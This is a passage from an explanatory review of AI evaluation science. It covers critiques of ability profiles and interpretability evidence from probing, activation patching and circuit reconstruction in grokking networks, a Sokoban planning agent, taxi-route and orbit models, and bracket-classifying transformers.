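Several follow-up papers extend the method more than they test it. *Scales++* (2025) uses such ratings to choose small subsets of benchmark items, so that evaluation takes less computation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, alongside what it can do. This matters for the CoinRun agent, because a profile of its abilities could correctly show that it can get past obstacles and enemies without showing that it will leave the coin behind.

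### Who chooses the dimensions

An ability profile contains only the abilities that somebody thought to list. Burnell and colleagues chose their features from theory, and Zhou and colleagues adapted a list that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. Another team could have made a different list, and good predictions wouldn't show which list was right. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 inputs predicted success nearly as well as all 19, so accurate predictions can't confirm that there are 18 separate demands.

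They reply that two dimensions are distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other, even if existing benchmarks rarely contain such items. Most correlations between their scales were low or moderate, which supports this, although conceptual learning correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. They also say the list isn't final. New benchmarks with purer items would give a better answer than more analysis of the old ones.

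The levels are also open to question. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne test might be level 4 for modelling other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should solve a level 4 item, but most five-year-olds pass this test. So level 4 in modelling minds may not be comparable with level 4 in physics.

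They also intend that doubling a demand will halve the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). Their fitted curves can't follow this rule exactly, because log-odds are positive when the chance of success is above 50%, and halving a positive number never makes it negative. A model that started above 50% would therefore never fall below it, however hard the items became.

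*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to set the levels more reliably. It takes items with recorded human results and uses a language model to estimate from those results how many people worldwide could solve each item. Real human data are an improvement on a rule of thumb, but extrapolating from the people tested to the world's population still depends on a language model's judgement.

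### Whether human abilities fit machines

Mitchell's objection applies whichever competencies are listed. A test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines because it relies on assumptions about how the test-taker works. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually learned a lot of medicine, since nobody can memorize the answers to every question. A language model may have trained on millions of similar questions, so the same score is weaker evidence of the same ability.

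Melanie Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from researchers who study babies and animals, since they can't assume their subjects have adult human abilities. She recommends running control experiments, varying test items in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who has the ability, and investigating how the answers are produced. She and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then repeated them with made-up alphabets. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, while the models did substantially worse.

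In another study, her group asked o3 and two other reasoning models to solve simple grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models' answers were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's stated rule may not be the one it followed.

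Mitchell also describes how long it can take to settle such questions. A 2007 study reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a second team suggested that the infants simply liked the puppet's bounce at the top, and the first team's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024, a repeat of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Few claims about the abilities of language models have been challenged and retested in this way.

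Defenders of general scales can accept much of this. Zhou and colleagues left out human abilities that they considered uninformative about machines, such as working memory and processing speed. They can also check whether a scale fits a machine, because a model's success should fall as the demand rises. Success fell steeply, and similarly across models, on the scales for attention and for knowing what one knows. It fell much more gradually on the scale for knowledge of social science, so that scale did less to separate success from failure. A falling curve still doesn't prove that a model solves items as people do, but Hu notes that researchers disagree about whether having an ability requires this. Evaluators don't need such proof to predict success, but they may need it to know when their predictions will stop working.

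### Cause or summary

Zhou and colleagues say their method gives causal explanations. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and fails an item that demands 4, they attribute the failure to insufficient ability. A critic can object that this is circular, because the ability of 2 only summarizes earlier failures on similar items. Burden and colleagues are more cautious, and say they don't treat statistical factors extracted from test scores as real capabilities.

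The charge of circularity is too strong when the profile predicts results on tasks that weren't used to fit it. But a profile can predict success without identifying its causes, just as a postcode can predict income. A better test is to change one ability and see whether success rises mainly on the tasks that the profile says were limited by it. Suppose the agent with an ability of 3 in navigation and 1 in memory gets a notepad that raises its memory to 4. If the profile describes real and separate abilities, success should rise from 9% to 53% on tasks that demand 2 in navigation and 3 in memory, but only from 9% to 12% on tasks that demand 5 in navigation and 0 in memory. If both improve equally, "memory" is the wrong label for the ability the notepad changed.

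Changing one demand at a time, such as moving the reward in Déletang and colleagues' maze without changing the floor, would be a weaker version of the same test. Neither the Animal-AI analyses nor the random forests include such an experiment. They fit patterns in existing results, or in benchmarks that others had designed for other purposes.

### Whether a profile holds in another regime

Unlike an average score, an ability profile can predict success on a new mix of familiar demands. If a user's tasks need more memory than the test tasks did, the evaluator can put the new demands into the formula that predicts success. This works only if the agent's abilities stay the same when conditions change.

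A competency profile can make wrong predictions when its task ratings omit a relevant feature, as the wall-following maze agent shows. An evaluator could rate loop-free mazes by size and corridor length, fit a high navigation ability, and confirm it on thousands of new loop-free mazes. The profile would then wrongly predict success in mazes where the goal stands beside a free-standing block, which creates a loop. Because the ratings did not include loops, the fitted ability would be equally consistent with wall-following and the intended rule. Since no finite set of tests can certify an ability under every condition, the evaluator has to state which conditions the profile covers.

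Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on new benchmarks to gaps in their collection of items, and expect better coverage of the demands to remove it. That is plausible for text questions, and adding benchmarks would test it. One of the study's co-authors, who acknowledges a likely bias, goes further in the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* and expects such methods to become useful for safety evaluations once they include propensities. But the collection contains few tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and better coverage of the 18 listed demands won't help if a task depends on a demand that isn't listed.

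An evaluator who thinks of loops can add them to the list of demands, test the agent on mazes with and without them, and refit the profile. By then, the out-of-regime test has already exposed the shortcut. The refitted profile is still useful because it can predict how loops combine with the other demands, for example in large mazes that also require a lot of memory, without a separate test of every combination.

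## Finding the structure a model has acquired

A wall-following agent and a systematic explorer get the same score in loop-free mazes, but only the explorer has to keep a record of the corridors it has tried. Researchers with access to an agent's network can look for such a record in its activations, the numbers its internal units compute as it runs.

Evidence about a network's internal structure can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some information can be read from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so changing it inside the network changes what the agent does. The strongest describes the mechanism, the internal computation that leads from observation to action. Showing that information is present doesn't establish the other two claims, because an agent in a maze could still follow the wall even if its network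 contained a perfect record of the corridors it has tried.

### Three methods on a toy network

Suppose an agent at a junction sees two lamps, A and B, and should turn right if exactly one of them is lit. Let x and y stand for the lamps, with 1 for lit and 0 for unlit. The network has three internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), h₃ = x.

Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and the agent turns right if the output is above 0.5.

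| Lamps (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |

A researcher who doesn't know these formulas might begin with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations. To look for lamp A, the researcher runs the network on many cases, records the three units, labels each case "A lit" or "A unlit", fits a simple classifier to some of the cases and tests it on the rest. The probe gets every case right because h₃ copies lamp A. Given only h₁ and h₂, it would get at most 75% right if the four cases were equally common, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) give those units the same values.

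The perfect score shows that information about lamp A is present, but not that the network uses it. In fact, h₃ has no effect on the output. Researchers usually also train a probe on the raw input, because a flexible probe might compute the quantity itself. Here that comparison would show the finding is unremarkable, since lamp A is visible in the input.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a unit. The researcher picks two runs that end differently, such as (1, 0), where the agent goes right, and (0, 0), where it goes left, then repeats the first run while overwriting one unit with its value from the second. Overwriting h₃ leaves the output at 1. Overwriting h₁ reduces it to 0 and the agent turns left, so the network uses h₁. Testing h₂, which is 0 in both runs, requires a different pair. If the second run is (1, 1) instead, overwriting h₂ with 1 reduces the output to −1 and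 the agent again turns left.

Researchers can also set a unit to zero (ablation) or push the activations in a direction found by a probe. These edits test the same claim as patching, without copying activations from another run.

To describe the mechanism, the researcher has to reconstruct the circuit, the set of units and connections that carries out the computation. In this network, the weights show that h₁ counts the lit lamps, h₂ detects when both are lit, and the output subtracts 2 in that case. The researcher then tests this description by removing everything outside the circuit and setting each unit to the value the description predicts. If the outputs stay the same, the description accounts for the behaviour. Unlike the other methods, it also shows that the network reaches its decision without computing which lamp is lit.

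### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete reconstruction of the structure a network learned for addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

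The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. For a few whole numbers k, it converts a and b into the angles θ = w_k·a and φ = w_k·b, where w_k = 2πk/113, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles, which gives θ + φ = w_k(a + b), by means of two standard trigonometric identities:
cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ,
sin(θ + φ) = sin θ · cos φ + cos θ · sin φ.
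3. It gives every possible answer c the score Σ α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over the chosen k with a weight α_k for each, and picks the answer with the highest score.

The network that the researchers studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 and the right answer, c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5 if the weights are equal. The network needs several values of k to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. With all five, 45 scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

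Nanda and colleagues gathered evidence for all three kinds of claim. They read the sines and cosines of a + b from the network's middle layer, where these functions explained 93% to 98% of the variation along the relevant directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas that each used a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

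Knowing the mechanism, they could trace how it had formed. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well those versions did on the training sums with the five frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the five frequencies alone gave better and better results, and performance on the training sums increasingly depended on them. The held-out loss did not reveal this change, because it stayed high and flat throughout. Held-out accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers.

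These measures could not have forecast the jump at the time, because the researchers needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. The researchers also say they can't predict when such a jump will come. The analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with one task. Only 12,769 sums exist, so an evaluator could establish the finished network's behaviour completely by testing them all. The reconstruction explains how the network gets its answers, but it can't reveal any failure that such a test would miss.

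### Different algorithms with the same answers

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the name "Clock algorithm" for the method above and reports that networks with a similar structure often get the same answers with a different one, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Changing a network's width, or the strength of the attention step that combines the two numbers, could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

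Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can implement one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a less detailed description and treats Clock and Pizza as versions of one more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers represented by pictures, which gives some support for a common pattern across very different systems.

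An evaluator who has analyzed the internals of one network can't assume that another works the same way, even if the two have similar designs and both score perfectly.

### Reading an agent's plans

Unlike an adding network, which gives a single answer, an agent has to choose actions whose consequences may come much later. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

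The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. It solves more levels when it gets a few extra time steps to compute before its first move. This suggests that it plans, but other internal processes could produce the same improvement.

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict from one square's numbers whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Both kinds did far better than probes given the raw board. This result is more informative than finding lamp A in the toy network, because the agent's future moves aren't visible in the input.

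When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate during extra thinking time, as one would expect if the agent was still working on its plan.

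### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. Edits to the agent's own path made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for the agent's path and 4% to 31% for a box's path. The agent clearly uses the information, although the sample is smaller than it looks because the 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections.

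*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard difficult levels. The table compares how well four probes predicted the future with how often an edit based on each probe changed the agent's action as intended. Prediction is measured by F1 score, where a perfect probe scores 100.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Successful edits (%) |
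|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 |

Good prediction doesn't guarantee a large effect. However, the 49% success rate for box-direction edits understates how well they worked, because the agent often avoided moves that would have ruined the level. The rate was 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if it worked for at least one of the three alternative directions without causing an obvious dead end.

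The low figures don't prove that the agent ignores the other information. Each edit changed only one square, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later located the same network's plans in individual channels, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers taken across the whole board. Directly editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the probe. The probe had given some of its weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

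### How the agent builds a plan

With the plans located, Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the planning circuit from the network's weights. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds such a path as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent start short path segments beside them.
2. Other filters extend each segment by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
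3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. These values can also spread back along a bad path and erase it, which allows another route to form.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The filters that extend a path to the right encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. They are therefore part of a world model (an internal representation of how the environment's states change) that the agent learned from rewards alone.

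The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as part of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a 41% drop, so their larger number does not fully explain the difference. The reconstruction is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation, but the main parts also appeared in four other networks trained separately.

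The two studies by Taufeeque's group leave some doubt about whether this process counts as search. The 2024 study found no sign that the agent forms several complete plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, though it reports this with low confidence. The circuit found in 2025 does choose between competing paths, but the values in its path channels don't fall as a path gets longer, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent choose the longer one.

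### Larger and altered levels

The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes, and the final part of its network works only with boards of that size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with one built from probes and left the planning layers unchanged. On a collection of levels made by people, the modified agent solved 221 of 486 within the original size limits (45%), 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension (19%) and 64 of 484 that were larger in both (13%). The planning layers therefore work on some boards larger than any in training. But the larger levels may also be harder, and the study did not compare the agent with one trained on large boards, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

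Zigzag corridors are a cleaner test because they are long but require no clever decisions. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how much thinking time it had. Based on the reconstructed circuit, the researchers multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4. This made long paths more stable, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. Because they report only one such level, the result shows that the mechanism can handle longer paths, but not how reliably.

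Bush and colleagues also found sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, in levels where walls appeared or vanished during play, and even in levels where the agent was missing from the board. These are hand-made examples, so they don't provide a success rate.

### Maps and laws inferred from behaviour

Outsiders rarely have access to the activations of commercial models, but they can sometimes infer structure from behaviour. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through New York City, written as sequences of turns. The models then generated routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training, and nearly always chose turns that the real streets allow. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist and could not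 fit into the city.

To measure this incoherence, they used the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory. By this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction and have the same destination. If the routes end at different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

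Checking only the next turn can miss inconsistencies, because a model may make the same predictions for the next turn after two histories that lead to the same state, but different predictions three turns later. One model trained on random walks through the streets was tested on whether it treated such histories alike. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn and 50% on the full test.

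The same study examined two models of the board game Othello, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with another legal one. The model trained on artificial games still played almost entirely legal games, while the other began to fail immediately. The study's tests had found a coherent world model only in the model trained on artificial games. Those games probably covered a wider variety of positions, since experts avoid most legal moves.

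Accurate prediction can hide the same problem in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted held-out trajectories accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer's predictions implied a law that makes no physical sense, and the law changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used. They conclude that the model had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

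Orbits can be predicted without knowing about forces, since Kepler described the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them. This could explain the wrong force law but not the inconsistency, because Kepler's laws are the same for every planet. The extra training, however, complicates the interpretation. It shows which law the model tends towards when it learns about forces, which isn't necessarily one it was already using to predict orbits.

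### When an agent must have a world model

These models predicted well without a coherent world model, so good performance on one kind of task evidently doesn't require one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that good performance on a wide enough range of goals does. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem makes these assumptions:

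- The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and the transition probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy and accepts goals as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences.
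- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy with different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 24 percentage points with n = 11 and 7 points with n = 101. If an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals with 101 steps, the limit is still 10 points. For a rare event with P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 1.5 points. This is larger than the probability itself, so the limit doesn't rule out an agent that assigns the event zero probability.

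The proof gives the agent a series of goals, each of which can be met in two ways. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent must push it ten times and achieve either "it opens at most r times" or "it opens more than r times", and its actions show which of the two it is pursuing. With r = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so an optimal agent pursues that. With r = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so an optimal agent switches. A switch at 7 implies that the door's chance of opening is between about 64% and 73%. An agent with δ = 0.5 can make some wrong choices when the two chances are close, so it might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the range is wider. Longer sequences of pushes give a more precise estimate.

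Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents didn't meet the last assumption, because they failed completely on some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but real environments are much larger.

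The theorem doesn't establish what more limited agents must know. An agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal by knowing which action is most likely to produce it, without knowing how likely that is. The researchers prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. The theorem also doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent or the wall-follower, because neither accepts different goals, or to the Sokoban agent, which has one goal in a game where some pushes can never be undone. The Sokoban agent learned part of a world model even though the theorem doesn't require it to.

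The taxi models don't contradict the theorem either, because they don't meet its conditions. They generate plausible routes to a destination, which is a much narrower skill than achieving every sequence of sub-goals from every starting point. In a city where each turn always leads to the same place, every P is 0 or 1 and the error limit is zero, so the policy of an agent that did meet the conditions would determine the map exactly.

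For agents that meet the conditions, the theorem shows that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. It also doesn't identify a mechanism, and a sceptic could object that the calculation, rather than the agent, assembles the world model from thousands of separate choices. But the calculation needs no access to activations, so it could in principle be applied to a commercial model that outsiders can only query.

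The theorem also covers new goals only when the environment stays the same. Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does, because an agent can pursue every goal optimally in a familiar environment without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other.

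## Whether internal structure predicts behaviour in new conditions

An evaluator who has found a mechanism inside an agent would like to use it to predict what the agent will do in conditions that nobody has tested. The prediction depends on four assumptions:

1. The researchers have identified the mechanism correctly. If every dead end in the training mazes has the same floor tile, a unit that seems to register dead ends may only register the tile.
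2. The agent uses the mechanism. The toy network's third unit carried perfect information about lamp A but had no effect on the output.
3. The mechanism stays in use under the new conditions. A record of explored corridors is no help if it stops updating in mazes larger than those in training.
4. No rival mechanism takes over. An agent might explore systematically in familiar mazes and fall back on following the wall in strange ones.

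On familiar inputs, probes and patching can test whether researchers have found the right mechanism and whether the agent uses it. They give no direct evidence about what the mechanism does on untested inputs.

### The argument for studying process

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that evaluators need evidence about process as well as scores. The claim that a system reasons is a claim about the mechanism behind its answers, and a score doesn't identify that mechanism.

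Konigsberg compares AI evaluation to psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, when behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and ruled out questions about mental processes. Later psychologists found ways to infer those processes. In a 1971 experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. Their response time rose in proportion to the difference in angle, which suggests they mentally rotated one of the objects.

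However, the experimenters in 1971 also measured only behaviour. They learned about the process by choosing an informative comparison. Konigsberg's evidence about language models is similar. In one test, adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered some scores by more than 20 points. Konigsberg counts such tests as evidence about process, along with tests of transfer, records of how abilities develop in training, and analysis of the network itself. The argument is a good reason to design tests that distinguish between mechanisms, but it doesn't establish that evaluators have to analyse the network's internals. Whether they do depends on whether internal analysis can predict behaviour they haven't yet observed.

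### Predicting an agent's rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on two populations of small transformers. The first consisted of 270 models that classified strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. In training, the true strings had correctly nested brackets, as in (())(), and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model can classify every training string correctly by checking either that the numbers are equal or that the brackets nest correctly.

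The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, as in )(. The counting rule gives "true" for all of them and the nesting rule gives "false". The models differed in their number of layers, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights. All of them scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the kind used in training, but on the test strings some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule and some followed neither.

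An attention head sets how strongly one position in a text draws on each of the others. Li and colleagues looked for heads that tracked violations, which are positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, the third bracket is a violation. A head qualified if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

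None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head gave the nesting rule's answer to more than half of the test strings. Of the models that did so, 68% had a qualifying head. A qualifying head was therefore a reliable sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence that it had not.

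Li and colleagues also tested how well such signs predict which rule a model learned, using models held out when fitting the predictor. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for distinguishing models that learned nesting from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The attention statistics are 15 simple numbers, such as the largest attention weight, and the training settings are depth, width and weight decay.

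| Predictor | Models held out at random | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the networks' training settings predicted behaviour better than their internals did. The settings predicted well only because the held-out models shared them with models used for fitting. When Li and colleagues held out a whole combination of settings, predictions from the settings fell almost to chance, while the internal signs kept some predictive value. The results in this column come from only six combinations with 30 models each, so the exact values are uncertain.

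The second population was 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary was also the first auxiliary. In the test sentences, a different auxiliary came first. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

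Here the internal sign was an attention head in the first three layers that usually gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the test sentences. The head is a weaker predictor than that figure suggests, because the paper's figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did the same, including about 40% of those without the head. The head may also not have been tracking the main auxiliary specifically. The main auxiliary came first in every familiar sentence, so a head that attended to the first auxiliary would have qualified too.

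Li and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models. An evaluator in that position could tell which rule a model had learned by testing it on a few strings such as `)(`, which takes far less work than analysing attention. Internal signs would be more useful for an agent whose possible rules nobody has listed, but the study doesn't cover that case.

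### Rival mechanisms and patterns that predict without causing

Eighteen of the one-layer bracket models followed neither rule on the test strings and instead answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. This heuristic would get only about 75% of the familiar strings right, but the models scored at least 99% on those, so they must have used some other mechanism there. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A researcher who understood perfectly how the models handled familiar strings could therefore still have predicted the wrong answers for the test strings.

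To test whether the violation-tracking heads cause the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues flattened the attention in every head, so that each position drew equally on all earlier ones. In models with heads that always attended more to violations, flattening weakened the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help to carry it out. In models with sign-matching heads, which attended more to violations only when the string's last bracket was itself a violation, flattening strengthened the rule. The sign-matching heads interfered with the rule even though they were associated with it across the population of models.

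Correlations like this are common in other sciences. Li and colleagues mention that geneticists have linked red hair to a different tolerance of painkillers, and a doctor could use such a link without believing that hair colour affects pain.

The bracket result is limited because it sorts heads by their behaviour on the test strings, while a forecaster would have only their behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The question-forming models are a simpler case of a predictor that has not been shown to be a cause. Flattening their main-auxiliary heads changed the results on test sentences by less than one percentage point. This small change doesn't prove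 that the models don't use these heads, since other parts of the network may compensate.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust causal tests on familiar inputs, because a component that seems unimportant there may matter a lot on new ones. Flattening every head lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated across models (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere.

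### Pass marks for a mechanism

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose scoring mechanisms directly. An evaluator writes down rules that any network solving the task properly must satisfy, then counts how often a model satisfies them. Their test case is translating English requests into database queries. The schema, a short description of the database, gives the real names of the table and its columns, while the request uses synonyms. A request might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy" when the schema calls them "website" and "backup". The model is meant to look up the real names in the schema.

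The researchers trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model, one with schemas in its prompts and one without. The copy without schemas could learn only which database names usually go with which English words. The table shows the results in percent, where an exact match means the whole query is correct.

| Schemas in training | Schema in the test prompt | Exact match | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
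| No | No | 72.1 | 93.5 |
| No | Yes | 10.4 | 83.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0 | 99.1 |

The model trained without schemas got 93.5% of the names right without looking anything up, which Habibi and colleagues take as evidence that accuracy can't reveal the shortcut. They then ran both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema, and measured how strongly each model preferred the correct name to the alternative. A model passes an example if it satisfies three rules:

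- R1: changing the word shifts the model's preference by a minimum amount.
- R2: patching the activations at that word, in a single layer, restores at least 90% of the shift.
- R3: the layer that most often does this across all the examples also does it here.

The schema-trained model passed the check on 76% of the examples and the shortcut model on 59%. At other thresholds, the schema-trained model also scored 10 to 20 points higher. But the shortcut model had never seen a schema, so a check for whether a model looks up names in the schema should not have passed it so often.

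The rules may explain the high pass rate. The paper's definition of R1 counts a shift in either direction, so a model can satisfy it by becoming more confident in the right name after the schema changes to the wrong one. R2 is also easy to satisfy in the early layers. The two prompts differ in only one word, so overwriting that word's activations near the start of the network is almost the same as putting the original word back. Doing so would restore the preference whatever the later layers did. In the schema-trained model, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.

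Ordinary scores separate the models at least as well. Habibi and colleagues contrast the 17-point gap in pass rates with a gap of about 5 points in names correct, but the gap in exact matches is 22 points. When both models get the schema, the exact-match gap is 84 points (94.0% against 10.4%), though some of that larger gap probably comes from the unfamiliar prompt format. The shortcut model still got 83.6% of the names right. If each query contains two names, it got both right in at least 67% of queries, so most of its failures must involve other parts of the query. A fairer out-of-regime test would score only the names and use schemas whose names never appeared in training with the English words being tested. A model that reads the schema should copy the new names, while the shortcut model should produce the names it learned to associate with those words.

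Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the true mechanism is known, and that patching can restore an answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They also limit the proposal to tasks with a clearly defined intended algorithm.

### Simplified explanations on unfamiliar inputs

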